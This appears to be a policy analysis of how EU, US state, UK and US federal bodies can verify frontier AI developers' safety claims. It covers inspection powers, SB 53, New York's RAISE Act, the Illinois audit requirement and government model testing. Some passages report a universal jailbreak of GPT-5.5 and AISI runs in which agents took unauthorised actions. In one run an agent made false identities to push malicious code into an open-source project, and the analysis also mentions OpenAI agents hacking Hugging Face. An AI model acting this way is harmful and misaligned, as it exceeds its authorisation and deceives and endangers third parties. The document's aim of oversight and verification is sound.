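When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution against conflicts of interest, but it may be awkward to apply because many of the people best qualified to evaluate a frontier model learned how by working with the companies. The regulation doesn't exclude them automatically, and a provider may object to an expert but can't veto one.

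The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. It could keep a model off the European market based on evidence that at first sight points to a violation. This is the AI Office's closest equivalent to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft.

A company might argue in court that the Commission gave itself the power to order interim measures without lawmakers' approval. Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 of the AI Act don't mention interim measures, and the Act authorised the Commission only to write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards.

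A fine would take longer. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It generally has five years from the violation to impose the fine, and each investigative step, such as a new information request, restarts the clock, up to a limit of ten years. (The limit excludes time spent in court.)

### The right to enter premises

Officials' power to enter a building comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI (2026), not from any of these rules. That law, better known for postponing the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, came into force on 27 July and added Article 75a to the Act.

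During an inspection, AI Office staff may enter a company's premises and examine its books and data, whatever they are stored on. They may copy records, ask employees for explanations and record the answers, and seal rooms or files while the inspection lasts. If the company obstructs the inspection, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary.

Some countries require a judge's permission for such a visit. The judge can check that the planned measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but can't reconsider whether the inspection is needed or demand the AI Office's case file. The AI Office must tell the national authority before inspecting. Article 75a doesn't require the Office to warn the company, and the EU market surveillance law it builds on expressly allows unannounced inspections.

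A company that refuses an inspection ordered by formal decision faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day. The AI Office can also fine a company that refuses.

These inspection powers are close to those of the FDA, but they apply only to the AI systems that Article 75(1) assigns to the AI Office. The main group is systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. This group has exceptions for critical infrastructure, the courts, products such as medical devices, and some systems supplied by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. The other group is systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

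The duties an inspector could enforce today for an ordinary chatbot have little to do with catastrophic risk. The chatbot must tell people they are talking to a machine, and new systems must mark the images they generate as artificial, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Act also bans certain practices. The much longer list of duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027. A developer's duty to prevent its model from helping with a biological weapon concerns the model, and Article 75a gives no right of entry to check it.

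The line may be less strict in practice. Officials can use information from an inspection for the purposes of the whole Act, so if they were checking a chatbot and found evidence that the developer had faked a safety test, they could probably use it in a case about the model. But they would need a genuine reason to inspect the chatbot.

### A developer in California

Suppose a developer trains its models in San Francisco, keeps a sales and policy office in Dublin, and sells an assistant that runs on its own model. The AI Office could try to examine it in these ways:

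| What officials want to examine | Legal power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model, including its weights | Evaluation (Article 92) | One of the two grounds must apply |
| Safety-test logs and records of release decisions | Information request (Article 91) | The company gathers the files |
| The Dublin office, its records and its staff | On-site inspection (Article 75a) | The inspection must concern the assistant |
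| The assistant and its records, from Brussels | Remote inspection or an order for access (Article 75a) | The same, and the company runs the computers |
| The San Francisco laboratory | None | The company must agree |

Article 75a limits entry to premises "located in the Union", but it puts no such limit on remote inspections or orders for access. Inspectors at the Dublin office might also be able to insist on seeing files stored on a server in California, if the Dublin staff can open them. Nobody has tested how far these powers extend. Inspectors who want to question the safety team about a recent release will probably find that the team is in California.

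The same problem arises nearer to Brussels. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which has been outside the EU since Brexit.

The FDA uses access to the American market to get its inspectors into foreign factories. The EU has similar leverage over models, because a company that refuses access to its weights risks a heavy fine wherever it keeps them. But a developer can refuse to let the AI Office visit its laboratory in San Francisco without breaking any rule.

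How much this matters depends on what the officials are trying to check. They would learn more about a model's dangerous abilities from its weights than from visiting the building. To find a skipped test or a false log entry, they would want to question the people who did the work, but the law gives them no way to compel engineers in California to be interviewed.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

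The AI Office will learn most of what it knows about a developer from the developer's own documents. According to the European Commission, the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

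The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in 2025, turns these duties into more specific commitments. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the law. By September 2025, 27 had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Meta had not signed by May 2026 (Christoph).

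The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the transparency chapter, a signatory fills in and keeps up to date a standard form describing the model, which the AI Office can request. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, a signatory writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office, along with a report for each new model on how it tested the model, which safeguards it added and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

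The Code also requires qualified independent evaluators, in addition to the company's own staff, to test a model with systemic risk. A company can skip the outside tests if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. At least initially, the company itself judges whether its model is safe enough for the first exception, and it also chooses any outside evaluators.

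Signing also affects how closely the AI Office checks a company. The Commission has said that it will trust signatories more, while other companies can expect more requests and will have to give more detail (Christoph). This gives companies a reason to sign, and regulators with few staff have to set priorities. But signing is weak evidence that a company keeps its promises, and Davis-Besse shows the danger of checking a trusted company less.

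In an open letter to EU leaders, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for example about computing power and test results. The AI Office already has most of the legal powers it would need for this, but it seems to lack the staff and experience.

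### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, a Commission spokesman told Borak (2026).

Most of these companies probably got questions about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they followed the copyright rules. The Commission had picked developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

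The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Henna Virkkunen, its head of technology policy, would not name them. She told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they stopped people, or AI systems, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. The answers about evaluators could help the AI Office decide which companies' test results to trust, but all the answers are the companies' own accounts.

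Virkkunen added that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission had been in close contact with some for months. Informal talks may well produce franker answers than a formal request, but they leave less of a record, and Article 101 provides no specific fine for a misleading answer in a conversation.

It is not entirely clear whether companies were legally required to answer the requests. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 75a, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, though it may be fined for a false answer. But Article 75a covers AI systems. Article 91, which covers models, doesn't have a category of simple requests and obliges the provider to reply.

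Since these requests went to providers of models, Article 91 should apply, and a company would risk a fine by ignoring even the first request. In practice, the Commission seems likely to give companies a second chance. Euractiv reports that it can send another request if the first goes unanswered, and that a company faces a fine if it ignores both. A company that sends false information in reply to either request also risks a fine.

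According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that broke into outside systems, though legal experts dispute whether the Act covers those incidents.

There is no public record of an evaluation under Article 92 or an inspection under Article 75a. In the open letter that Uuk described in late November, the signatories were still urging the Commission to move from information requests to evaluations. The AI Office could have started an evaluation quietly, since Article 92 doesn't require it to publish anything, but it has probably done little more than request information.

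Four months is not long for a new regulator, and the Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, is some reason for patience. It opened a case against X within months of the law taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year (Christoph).

### Forty people, or 140?

Published staff numbers for the AI Office vary widely because they cover different groups at different times. The whole office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 (Transformer) and more than 140 some months later (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Many of these staff do other work, such as promoting European AI research.

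More than 40 of the 140 worked in the AI safety unit, which deals with the most advanced models. Politis reports that this unit and the regulation and compliance unit together had 71 people around the end of July 2026, which suggests that the compliance unit has about 30. The Commission expects to add roughly 40 posts to the two units during 2027.

Critics think this is too few. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the two units need at least 200 people (Transformer). Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, recommended at least 160 by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models (Christoph). The UK AI Security Institute, which has no equivalent law to enforce, had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical.

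The AI Office compares more favourably with the FDA, because the FDA has thousands of drug factories to cover and only a small number of companies train frontier models. Forty specialists could evaluate several models a year if they did little else. But they also have to read the companies' reports, answer questions about the rules and follow up incidents, and the next model may arrive before they have finished evaluating the last.

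The AI Office has difficulty hiring. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at a low rate, while technical staff at the leading companies can earn millions. Recruits must be EU citizens, and hiring takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. By autumn 2025, at least two people had left the AI Office for the UK institute (Transformer).

The AI Office has some outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, is now its chief scientific adviser (Politis). It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. A whistleblower exposed Ranbaxy, so the channel could be one of the more valuable things the AI Office has done so far.

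### The seven questions

1. **Can officials get in without consent?** Partly. The law lets them enter premises in the EU to check an AI product, and demand access to a model wherever the company keeps it. It gives them no right to enter a laboratory in California or London. They are not known to have used either power.

2. **Do they choose what to examine?** Yes for a model, since the Commission's decision specifies the access it wants. For internal documents they can choose the questions, but the company finds the files. So far they have only asked questions.

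3. **Do they see raw records and the product itself?** The law is strongest here. Officials can demand the weights and work with the model as an employee would. In practice they seem to have seen mainly what companies wrote or said to them.

4. **Are visits unannounced or continuous?** Inspections of European offices may be unannounced. A model evaluation starts with a written request and a deadline, so the company knows about it in advance. The implementing regulation also mentions companies sharing information in real time, which could support continuous monitoring, but there is no sign that this has begun.

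5. **Can they question staff?** Only during an inspection of premises in the EU. The people who train and test the most advanced models mostly work elsewhere, and the AI Office can send their employer written questions.

6. **Do they have enough competent people?** Not yet. The safety unit has some strong specialists, and the planned posts would help, but it would struggle to evaluate every frontier model before the next one came out.

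7. **Can they stop the activity?** They can stop sales. The Commission may have a model withdrawn from the European market, and in an emergency it may try to block one before formal proceedings begin. It has no clear power to halt training in California, or to stop a company there from using a model internally. It has not publicly used any of these powers against a frontier developer.

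## Do California's SB 53 and other state laws verify anything?

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires frontier AI developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them, and the state can sue the largest ones if they don't. It gives no official the power to enter a company, take its test logs or run its models. New York and Illinois have passed laws with much the same text that take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028.

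### Who is covered

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. The count includes any later fine-tuning. A model below that threshold falls outside the law, however capable it is. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

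Outsiders can't easily check how many operations a company used, and lawmakers seem to have noticed this. Annually from 1 January 2027 at the latest, California's technology department must recommend any changes the definitions need. It must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify who is covered.

### What a developer must write

A large developer must publish a safety framework on ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of internal deployment. The framework covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

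According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage these risks. The bill doesn't set the thresholds or specify how good the safeguards must be. A company could probably comply by following an undemanding framework.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card counts, so the law mostly requires what the leading companies already did. The reporting requirement applies only when a company makes a model available to others, so a model that only employees use needs no public report.

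For internal models, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it picks. The word "any" could give companies a reason to do fewer assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn of this incentive when a company must report only the assessments it carries out and the law sets no minimum. SB 53 limits the incentive a little, because the company's framework must describe how it assesses internal use and the company must do what the framework describes.

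### What the state can do with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services, better known for its work on wildfires and earthquakes, now runs an online portal for AI reports. Members of the public can also use it to report incidents (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*).

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. The report needs to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

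The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

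If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena think the fourth category is too hard to apply, because officials would often need the details of an incident to decide whether it qualifies, and the report is meant to supply those details. In August 2026 a state official told lawmakers that even the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

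The office must review incident reports and may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The law doesn't require it to review the summaries about internal models, and the clause on sharing reports doesn't mention them. From 2027 the office will send the governor and legislature an annual report on incidents, without company names. The public therefore doesn't yet know how many incidents companies have reported, if any.

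SB 53 does not let the office demand logs, interview engineers or test models. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law but face no fine under it.

California's Attorney General can also subpoena records in an investigation, and in a lawsuit the state could question employees under oath. Officials can therefore obtain the raw evidence, but only after somebody gives them a reason to look for it. In this respect SB 53 is most like the FDA's for-cause inspections, and it has no equivalent of the FDA's routine ones.

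### How a published promise can expose a false one

If a developer's framework promised a cyberattack test before any employee used a new model, skipping the test might have broken no law before SB 53. Now the law requires the developer to follow its framework, and falsely reporting that the test took place may also violate the ban on materially false or misleading statements. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead in reports on their internal models, since regulators can later use the written record as evidence against them. Their argument is convincing where the truth is likely to come out, but less so for a model that outsiders have never seen.

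The first public dispute over SB 53 shows how much an outsider can check by comparing a company's conduct with its promises. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have added them. The group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53.

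OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not, according to tests and its own experts. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI also called the framework's wording ambiguous and admitted it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there is no public sign that the state has fined anyone under SB 53.

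The Midas Project found the apparent mismatch within days, using only documents OpenAI had published. But it couldn't settle the argument without the test results and a ruling on what the framework meant. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already pointed out that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies an incentive to write vaguely, because vague commitments make violations harder to catch.

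A promise also has to stay put. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company doesn't have to list the changes. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of developers' frameworks and compared each important change with the company's own account of the revision:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
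| Changes that weakened or removed a commitment | 75% |
| Changes that the company's account did not clearly identify | 64% |
| Changes that the account did not mention even in general terms | 30% |
| Weakened commitments that the account did not clearly identify | 70% |
| Strengthened commitments that the account did not clearly identify | 52% |

The figures are approximate because an AI system did the first round of coding and only Zhu checked it by hand. Some of the revisions also predate SB 53. Still, a company can apparently explain why it changed its framework and leave readers unaware of much of what changed.

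A regulator could easily solve most of this by saving every version and using software to mark the differences. Readers can't always compare versions themselves. Anthropic publishes marked-up revisions of its main safety policy, but its separate compliance framework only lists the changes across four versions. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so nobody outside the company could check the list against them.

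### What employees can report

An employee may be the only person who can contradict a false log, as at Ranbaxy. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with directors and officers at least every quarter.

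These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer who maintains billing software and happens to see a faked result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report a violation, so she would probably have some protection if she exposed a false safety report, but less if she reported a danger that broke no rule.

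Even a well-protected whistleblower needs someone competent to assess what they report. The FDA could send inspectors to check the Ranbaxy whistleblower's claims, whereas California's Attorney General would have to open an investigation.

He has opened one into OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, according to Mission Local. In August a group of state attorneys general told the company that it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, among others (Attorneys General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026)). These older laws may be more useful than SB 53 because they don't depend on its narrow definition of an incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

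### New York adds an office and a register

New York's RAISE Act began as a different bill, but amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 brought it close to SB 53. The remaining differences mostly make it stricter. According to the text from the New York State Senate, a framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of concluding that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so, so it can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. The penalty is up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

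A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will receive the reports. It may pass on summaries about internal models as well as incident reports. It can write rules to implement the act (IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's powers to make and enforce rules as broad. The office could perhaps require much fuller incident reports, but the act's sections on frameworks, reports and registration give it no right to enter a company or test a model.

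Registration in New York is a little like a licence, because no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The company renews the statement every two years, but it covers only names, addresses, major owners and contact people, not whether the models are safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day (New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026)), which over a year comes to less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

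The fee may matter more than the form, because an office that the companies pay for can hire people without competing for money in the state budget every year. Staff who read these documents closely would be an improvement on an office that only receives them. A pending bill would also have the office set minimum standards for frameworks, but it was still in committee at its last recorded action, in May 2026 (LegiList's *S 10456*).

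The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so New York employees will have to rely on other laws.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two laws. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a broader shift away from relying only on what developers write about themselves.

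The developer retains the auditor, so it chooses the firm and normally pays it. The act sets requirements for access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Publication is valuable because it gives the public information about a company that the company didn't write. The Attorney General enforces the act, with the same maximum penalties as in New York (Latham & Watkins).

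How much the audit verifies will depend on what the auditor can access in practice. An auditor who sees the raw test logs, draws her own sample and interviews the testers could catch a skipped test, but one who receives only policies and a signed statement probably couldn't. Neither would be likely to detect a developer determined to deceive them.

The auditors will also have very few possible clients, which could make them reluctant to upset one. And since the audit covers whether a company complies with its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The Illinois audit still seems clearly better than no audit, mainly because a company that is audited every year will have to keep records good enough to show an auditor.

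SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state has since created a voluntary scheme for approved auditors and will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither law requires developers to be audited. In September 2026 Newsom ordered agencies to draft recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies and emergency shutdowns (Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

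### The case for starting with disclosure

Supporters of SB 53 think governments don't yet know enough to write good technical rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes a dilemma in which acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may expose people to serious harm. A disclosure law offers a way out because it produces evidence that later laws can use. It also leaves the choice of safety measures to the companies, which have most of the expertise.

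Disclosure is also cheap, because companies already write most of these documents and the state needs a portal and a few people to read them instead of an inspectorate. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* adds that disclosure leaves room for experiment and lets the state build its rules around demonstrated risks. This argument has some force because nobody has agreed on how dangerous a model may be.

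However, checking whether a company ran a test doesn't require agreement on what score is safe. California could let companies choose their own standards and still send inspectors to check whether they met them. The evidence argument also depends on developers reporting their results truthfully. If they leave out the worst ones, later laws will be based on a misleadingly favorable sample.

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General has real means of checking what companies claim, and only after something has aroused suspicion. Singer and colleagues therefore overstate what the law does when they write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify those claims, though they accept that California needs better ways of evaluating models and fuller reports of serious incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) describes the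 law more accurately. It argues that SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and makes enforcement depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

SB 53 was probably a reasonable first law for 2025, when the alternative was no law, but the case for passing no further laws is much weaker.

### The seven questions

1. **Can officials get in without consent?** No, in any of the three states. The Illinois auditor gets in because the law requires an audit, but she is not an official and the company decides which auditor to admit.

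2. **Do they choose what to examine?** No in California and New York, where the law lists the documents and the company writes them. An Illinois auditor may be able to choose her samples, though the audit's subject is compliance with the act.

3. **Do they see raw records and the product itself?** Not routinely. California's Attorney General can obtain records in an investigation, and companies in California and New York must keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years. The Illinois auditor may see more from 2028.

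4. **Are visits unannounced or continuous?** Neither. California and New York receive summaries about internal models roughly every quarter, and Illinois will have one audit a year, which the company can prepare for.

5. **Can they question staff?** Only in an investigation or a lawsuit. Employees can come forward themselves, and California and Illinois give some of them special protection.

6. **Do they have enough competent people?** It's too early to tell. California's emergency office has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report. New York's office will have money from the companies. Illinois is relying on private auditors, and few firms have done this kind of work.

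7. **Can they stop the activity?** No. All three states can seek fines, and New York can penalise a company that operates without registering. None of the laws lets officials halt training or block a release because a model is dangerous.

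## Does government testing by agreement amount to inspection?

British and American officials test frontier models themselves, often before release. The state laws give no official the power to do this. The testing depends on developers agreeing to provide their models, so it gives good evidence about a model but much less about the company that built it. In June 2026 the US government forced a developer to withdraw two models, which made the American arrangement look less voluntary.

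### How the institutes get models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been building a testing team since November 2023. Early on, it published results for four large language models, tested several others before release and arranged joint tests with its American counterpart.

The US counterpart, now called CAISI, is part of NIST, the national standards agency. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

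CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, by which time it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements let it test models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

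NIST's announcement doesn't mention model weights, reasoning records, the company's own test logs or staff interviews, though developers may provide some of these anyway. It also doesn't commit CAISI to publishing its results, and it describes the improvements that follow from testing as voluntary. AISI works in a similar way. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says AISI has published some of its findings and passes findings to developers to help strengthen their safeguards.

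Neither institute can fine a company that refuses to hand over a model, and if a company delivers one late, the testers simply have less time. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI was getting early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He did not rule out making such tests compulsory, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

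### Breaking GPT-5.5's safeguards

AISI and CAISI each tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI included both evaluations in its system card. AISI used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models AISI had tested, but it failed to complete a simulation of an industrial control system, which no other model had completed either. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success in them doesn't prove a model could break into a well-guarded company.

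AISI also attacked the model's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a way around them that works for a wide range of harmful requests. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious hacking query OpenAI had provided, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent.

AISI's test of OpenAI's safeguards was real verification, because AISI devised the attack and saw the answers itself. OpenAI chose the queries, but that matters little because the safeguards failed on them. If the safeguards had blocked the attack, the result would have been less convincing, because OpenAI might have designed its filters around similar queries.

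Whether testers find something dangerous also depends on how hard they look. AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). For example, if a model completes an attack in one attempt out of 20 on average, testers have about a 40% chance of seeing it succeed in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 100.

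In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the US government a large amount of computing power for testing and research. That should make the tests more thorough, but it also gives Anthropic some influence over how closely officials can examine its models.

### Agents without filters

In late July 2026 AISI did 122 test runs in which AI agents carried out hacking exercises. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters for hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the most they could do.

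Across 10 of the runs, the agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised, 17 of which involved Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve the code. The attempt failed, and eWeek reports that AISI found no real-world harm.

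Officials learned this from their own records, not from either company's account. But the results are for models without their usual filters, and ordinary customers don't get those versions. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a dilemma in testing Fable 5, the version of the same Anthropic model with stronger safeguards. Testing it without the filters measures a product the public can't use, but scores obtained with them may soon be out of date because Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time.

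A law that made testing compulsory would have to specify what a company must hand over, because a model with passwords, software tools and an internet connection is much more dangerous than the same model when it can only answer questions.

### Testing a model and inspecting a company

FAA pilots fly a new type of aircraft before the agency approves it, but those flights could not have shown that one Alaska Airlines jet would later leave the factory without four bolts. Tests of AI models have a similar limit. CAISI could reliably measure a model's hacking ability in August without learning whether the developer had run the test it reported in June.

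Testers also depend on the developer to tell them which models exist. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, calls undisclosed models an important loophole. *After Mythos*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, argues that the government needs more insight into how companies secure their advanced internal models. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but it has no list of models to choose from unless a company supplies one.

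Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI wants the government to be able to investigate serious incidents and to see more of what companies do with models internally. Officials would then examine the company as well as the model.

### The June order

The American arrangement changed quickly in the summer of 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 May | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
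| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on frontier AI and cybersecurity |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic withdraws them |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions on Anthropic |
| 8 July | The government reportedly clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
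| Early August | The government reportedly finishes its testing framework but doesn't publish it |

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it. The government may have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose.

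BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could presumably offer less. The order's benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that was very good at helping people make biological weapons could fall below the threshold if it was mediocre at hacking.

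The order replaced an approach that was compulsory but relied more on documents. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to send the government information about their training, security and test results, according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Trump revoked that order on his first day in office. Officials may well learn more from testing models than they did from reading about them, but they can test only as long as the companies agree to it.

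### Eighteen days of export controls

Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

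Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

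The order used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. LawAI explains that these rules can also cover showing controlled software to a foreigner inside the United States. They generally don't cover software that its maker has published for anyone to use, so they would be a poor way to recall a model whose weights are freely available.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. It found that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It also complained that the order gave no specific reasons and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

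The earlier tests and Amazon's discovery are consistent, because the testers had failed to find a jailbreak that worked broadly and Amazon's technique was narrow. But nobody had agreed on how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government should act, so the same facts could support keeping the model on sale or withdrawing it.

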